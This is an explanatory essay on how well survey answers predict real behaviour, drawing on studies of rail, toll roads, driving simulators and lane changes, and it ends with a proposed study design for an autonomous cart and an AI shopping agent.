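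The estimate of μ can also depend on which real choices researchers include. Alsaleh, Farooq and Patterson (2026), in *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada*, used phones to track 100 people in Toronto and Montréal and asked them about 622 possible changes to trips they had made. The survey's scale, μ, was 0.30 when compared with all 14,502 usable trips, but 0.49 when compared only with the trips that had prompted a question. Much of the apparent noise in the answers therefore came from including trips that had prompted no question.

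### A forecast for a railway

In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada (1991) applied a joint model to a route in Japan. Four of its 26 daily trains had more comfortable carriages at no extra cost, and these were always full. The operator wanted to know how many people would switch from buses and cars if it upgraded more trains.

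The researchers used 255 actual choices between rail, bus and car. They also asked bus and car passengers to rank the three under several scenarios, including one with 13 upgraded trains a day, producing 434 stated choices. They estimated a scale of 1.33 for the survey, which was not significantly different from 1. Their model predicted that 13 upgraded trains a day would add about 289,000 rail trips a year, an increase of 5.4%, while cutting the rail journey time by 10% would add only about 12,000.

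The model also estimated existing rail traffic at 5.36 million trips a year, compared with 5.37 million observed. Morikawa and colleagues found this match encouraging, but it is not evidence for the forecast, because a model with constants estimated from real choices will reproduce the existing shares. Comparing the forecast with passenger numbers after the upgrade would test it.

The data also give reason to doubt that survey answers and actual choices reflected the same trade-offs. Business travellers' actual choices implied that they valued an hour on the main part of the journey at about 1,500 yen, while the survey answers implied 400 yen and the joint model 560 yen. Morikawa and colleagues did not report a test of the shared weights, but their log-likelihoods give a test statistic of 14.3. This exceeds the threshold of 7.8 for four shared weights and one scale, so the test rejects the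 assumption that the weights were shared.

That result needs some caution. Most survey respondents answered several questions, and *Combining RP and SP data* points out that the standard method wrongly treats one person's answers as independent. The test may therefore reject too easily. The survey answers also came only from people who had chosen slower ways to travel, who may really have cared less about time than the rail passengers did.

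The doubt affects some forecasts more than others. The weight for travel time estimated from actual choices alone was 1.7 times the joint estimate, so faster trains might have attracted considerably more business travellers than the model predicted. The weight for better carriages came entirely from the survey, so the test can't check it.

Evidence from toll roads also shows that the trade-offs people make in surveys don't always match those they make in practice. *Valuing Time and Reliability* (Brownstone and Small, 2005) reports that commuters in southern California valued an hour saved in the morning at $20 to $40 when they chose whether to pay a real toll, but less than half as much in hypothetical choices. Surveys may usually measure comparisons better than totals, but a designer still has to check the particular comparison against observed behaviour.

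### When the same people answer and act

A survey can look wrong when its respondents have different preferences from the people whose behaviour was observed. Fayyaz, Bliemer and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stated Choices and Simulated Experiences* (2021) by giving the same 74 people in Sydney the same choices in a survey and a driving simulator. In each task, they could take a toll motorway that took six minutes or a free road that took between four and twelve minutes. In the simulator, they had to sit through the journey and pay any toll.

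People chose the motorway 36% of the time in the survey and 26% in the simulator. Both rates were lower among those who did the survey first (34% in the survey and 22% in the simulator) than among those who began in the simulator (39% and 33%).

Whether the trade-offs transferred from the survey to the simulator depended on the model. In a simple model, the weights for time, reliability and the size of the toll did not differ significantly between the two. In a model that allowed for two types of driver, the toll's weight in the simulator was only about a third of its weight in the survey. People also avoided the motorway more in the simulator whatever the toll, perhaps because they disliked paying one.

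In *Modelling lane changing behaviour in approaches to roadworks*, Hess, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) compared groups and individuals. Forty people used a driving simulator in Leeds to approach roadworks that closed two of the four lanes. Thirty-five of them also looked at still pictures from the simulator and said which lane they would want to be in.

As a group, the drivers described their own behaviour accurately. Between 400 and 200 yards from the closure, 83.6% of drivers in the simulator were in the lanes that would stay open, and 83.8% of survey answers named those lanes. But the distance at which each person said they generally liked to change lanes was almost uncorrelated with the distance at which they did so (r = 0.08).

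Hess and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to surrounding traffic, which could stop drivers from moving when they wanted to. Traffic can't be the whole explanation, because people were free to choose any lane in the pictures, and their general statements still had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 with those choices. The sample was also only 35 people. At that size, an observed correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value from about −0.26 to 0.40, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

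### Designing a study for an autonomous cart

Researchers could test all three senses of prediction with a cart in a large office building, where the same people pass through every day. The study would have five steps:

1. Participants watch films of a cart overtaking at two speeds and two distances, shot at a walker's eye level. They say whether they would step aside and when, and rate how safe they would feel.
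2. The researchers publish their predictions before anyone meets the cart.
3. Over the next few weeks, each participant meets the real cart at least four times on ordinary trips through the building, in a random order of speeds and distances. A steward can stop it at any time.
4. Sensors record when the person starts to move, how close the cart passes, and whether the person or the cart gives way. People who have not seen the survey answers check the recordings.
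5. After the last encounter, the researchers interview participants and show them some of the recordings.

The predictions should be precise enough for the observations to prove them wrong. For example, the researchers might predict that 40% to 50% of people will step aside for the slow cart, that each extra metre per second of speed will require 0.67 metres more room, and that people who say they would move early will tend to do so. To avoid repeating the weakness of the rail study, they should fit the joint model without the fast cart's close passes, then use it to forecast them.

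The interviews should cover why people moved and what they think other people do and expect, because the recordings show neither.

#### How many people to recruit

The number of participants needed to detect a correlation r is about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / C)² + 3, where C = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation. For a correlation of 0.3, C is 0.3095. Dividing their sum, 2.80, by C gives 9.05. Squaring that gives about 82, and adding 3 gives 85 people. With 35 people, the chance of detecting the same correlation would be only about 42%. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, the researchers would need 194 people.

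The 0.3 is the correlation the researchers would observe, which measurement error makes weaker than the true one. The design includes several encounters per person to reduce this error. A correlation of 0.3 would still mean that stated and actual behaviour share only 9% of their variation, too little to predict what one pedestrian will do.

#### Order and consent

Half of the participants should take the survey first and half should meet the cart first, because either experience may affect the other. Only the survey-first half can show whether a survey predicts how people behave when they have never met the cart, so that half needs 85 people and the whole study needs about 170. A small extra group could meet the cart without taking any survey until the end, to show whether answering questions changes how people walk.

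People also drop out. Fayyaz and colleagues recruited more than 300 people, but only 76 came to the laboratory. At that rate, the cart researchers would have to recruit almost 700 people to get 170 participants. Observing people where they already work should help, provided their employer has no part in recruiting them and never sees their data.

Getting consent is harder because people may walk differently if they know exactly when someone is watching. Participants could agree in advance to let sensors record them around the building for a month, without learning which encounters the researchers will analyse. Afterwards, the researchers should explain the study, including whether a hidden operator drove the cart, and let participants withdraw their recordings. Colleagues and visitors who didn't sign up will also cross the cart's path, so the building needs clear signs and another route,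 and the researchers should delete images of those people.

### How much checking an answer needs

A designer doesn't need the full study for every question.

| Type of question | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of manoeuvres | Which way of passing would disturb you least? | Try the favourite and its closest rival in real encounters. |
| Exact distance | How far away would the cart be when you moved? | Measure the distance on site and use that figure. |
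| Share who will yield | Would you step aside? | Count people where the cart will run, and count again after a few months. |
| Prohibition | Should the cart ever pass a running child without stopping? | Examine the reasons with the people at risk, and test any facts they rely on. |

Options that rank close together need a real trial, because a small error could reverse their order. When the goal is to estimate an exact distance or a share, the survey is useful mainly for planning the trial. A joint model can't validate a prohibition, because it describes how much of one thing people will give up for another, and someone who says a cart must never do something is refusing to make that trade.

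### Adapting the design to AI assistants and agents

A company could run a similar study of an AI agent that shops for its users. In the survey, users would choose between versions of the agent that differ in how often the agent asks for approval and how much its mistakes cost. Their answers would show how many extra approval requests people say they would accept to avoid, for example, $10 of mistaken purchases. The company would then publish its predictions and release the agent in stages.

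In the first stage, a few hundred of the surveyed users could have a spending limit of $20 and a refund for any mistake. The company would randomly assign each user an initial setting for how often the agent asks for approval, and let them change it. If everyone started with the same setting, the company couldn't tell whether users kept it because they wanted it or because they never bothered to change it. The company should raise the spending limit only if the rate of mistakes stays below a threshold set in advance.

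Usage records would show whether users change the setting, cancel purchases or approve them within a second. If users had agreed to it, the agent could also occasionally suggest an obviously wrong item to check whether they read the requests. The company could then compare the trade-off between interruptions and mistakes in the survey with the one in the records, using the same test as for the cart.

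A few months later, the same users would review a sample of their approvals and the results. Someone might have asked for control in the survey, approved every request unread, and then discovered a subscription they never wanted. They might now prefer fewer requests, each harder to ignore. Researchers would miss that preference if they relied only on the records, which would suggest that the person wanted no requests, or only on the first survey, which would suggest that they wanted many.

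Linking a person's survey answers to their usage records requires their permission, and some will refuse. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, offer a method that can work without the link. Researchers use the pattern of someone's answers to infer what kind of person they are, without assuming that people make the same trade-offs in a survey as in practice. For example, the answers can distinguish a user who wants to approve everything from one who wants to approve only large purchases, even if both exaggerate. Comparing users with similar answers but different settings can then show the effect of the settings, as long as the answers capture the traits that led people to choose their settings. If the survey and usage records can't be linked, the method gives a range for the effect instead of a single figure.

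Méango and colleagues tried the method on older Americans' decisions about work. Their survey answers implied that poor health would raise their chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points, but the effect estimated from their later behaviour was smaller. Combining the two sources gave results close to those from behaviour alone.

Online studies also have to check that their participants are real people. Alsaleh and colleagues offered 25 Canadian dollars for two weeks of tracking and attracted many fake accounts, some of which simulated journeys through the city. Similarly, a company that paid people to test a shopping agent could attract accounts run by other AI agents. Those agents' answers might closely match their behaviour, which could make the survey seem better at predicting human behaviour than it is.

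Usage records also leave out everyone except the user. If the agent orders five pairs of shoes and returns four, its user may be delighted while a small shop pays the postage. The company would have to ask shopkeepers separately, because users' satisfaction doesn't show what shopkeepers think.
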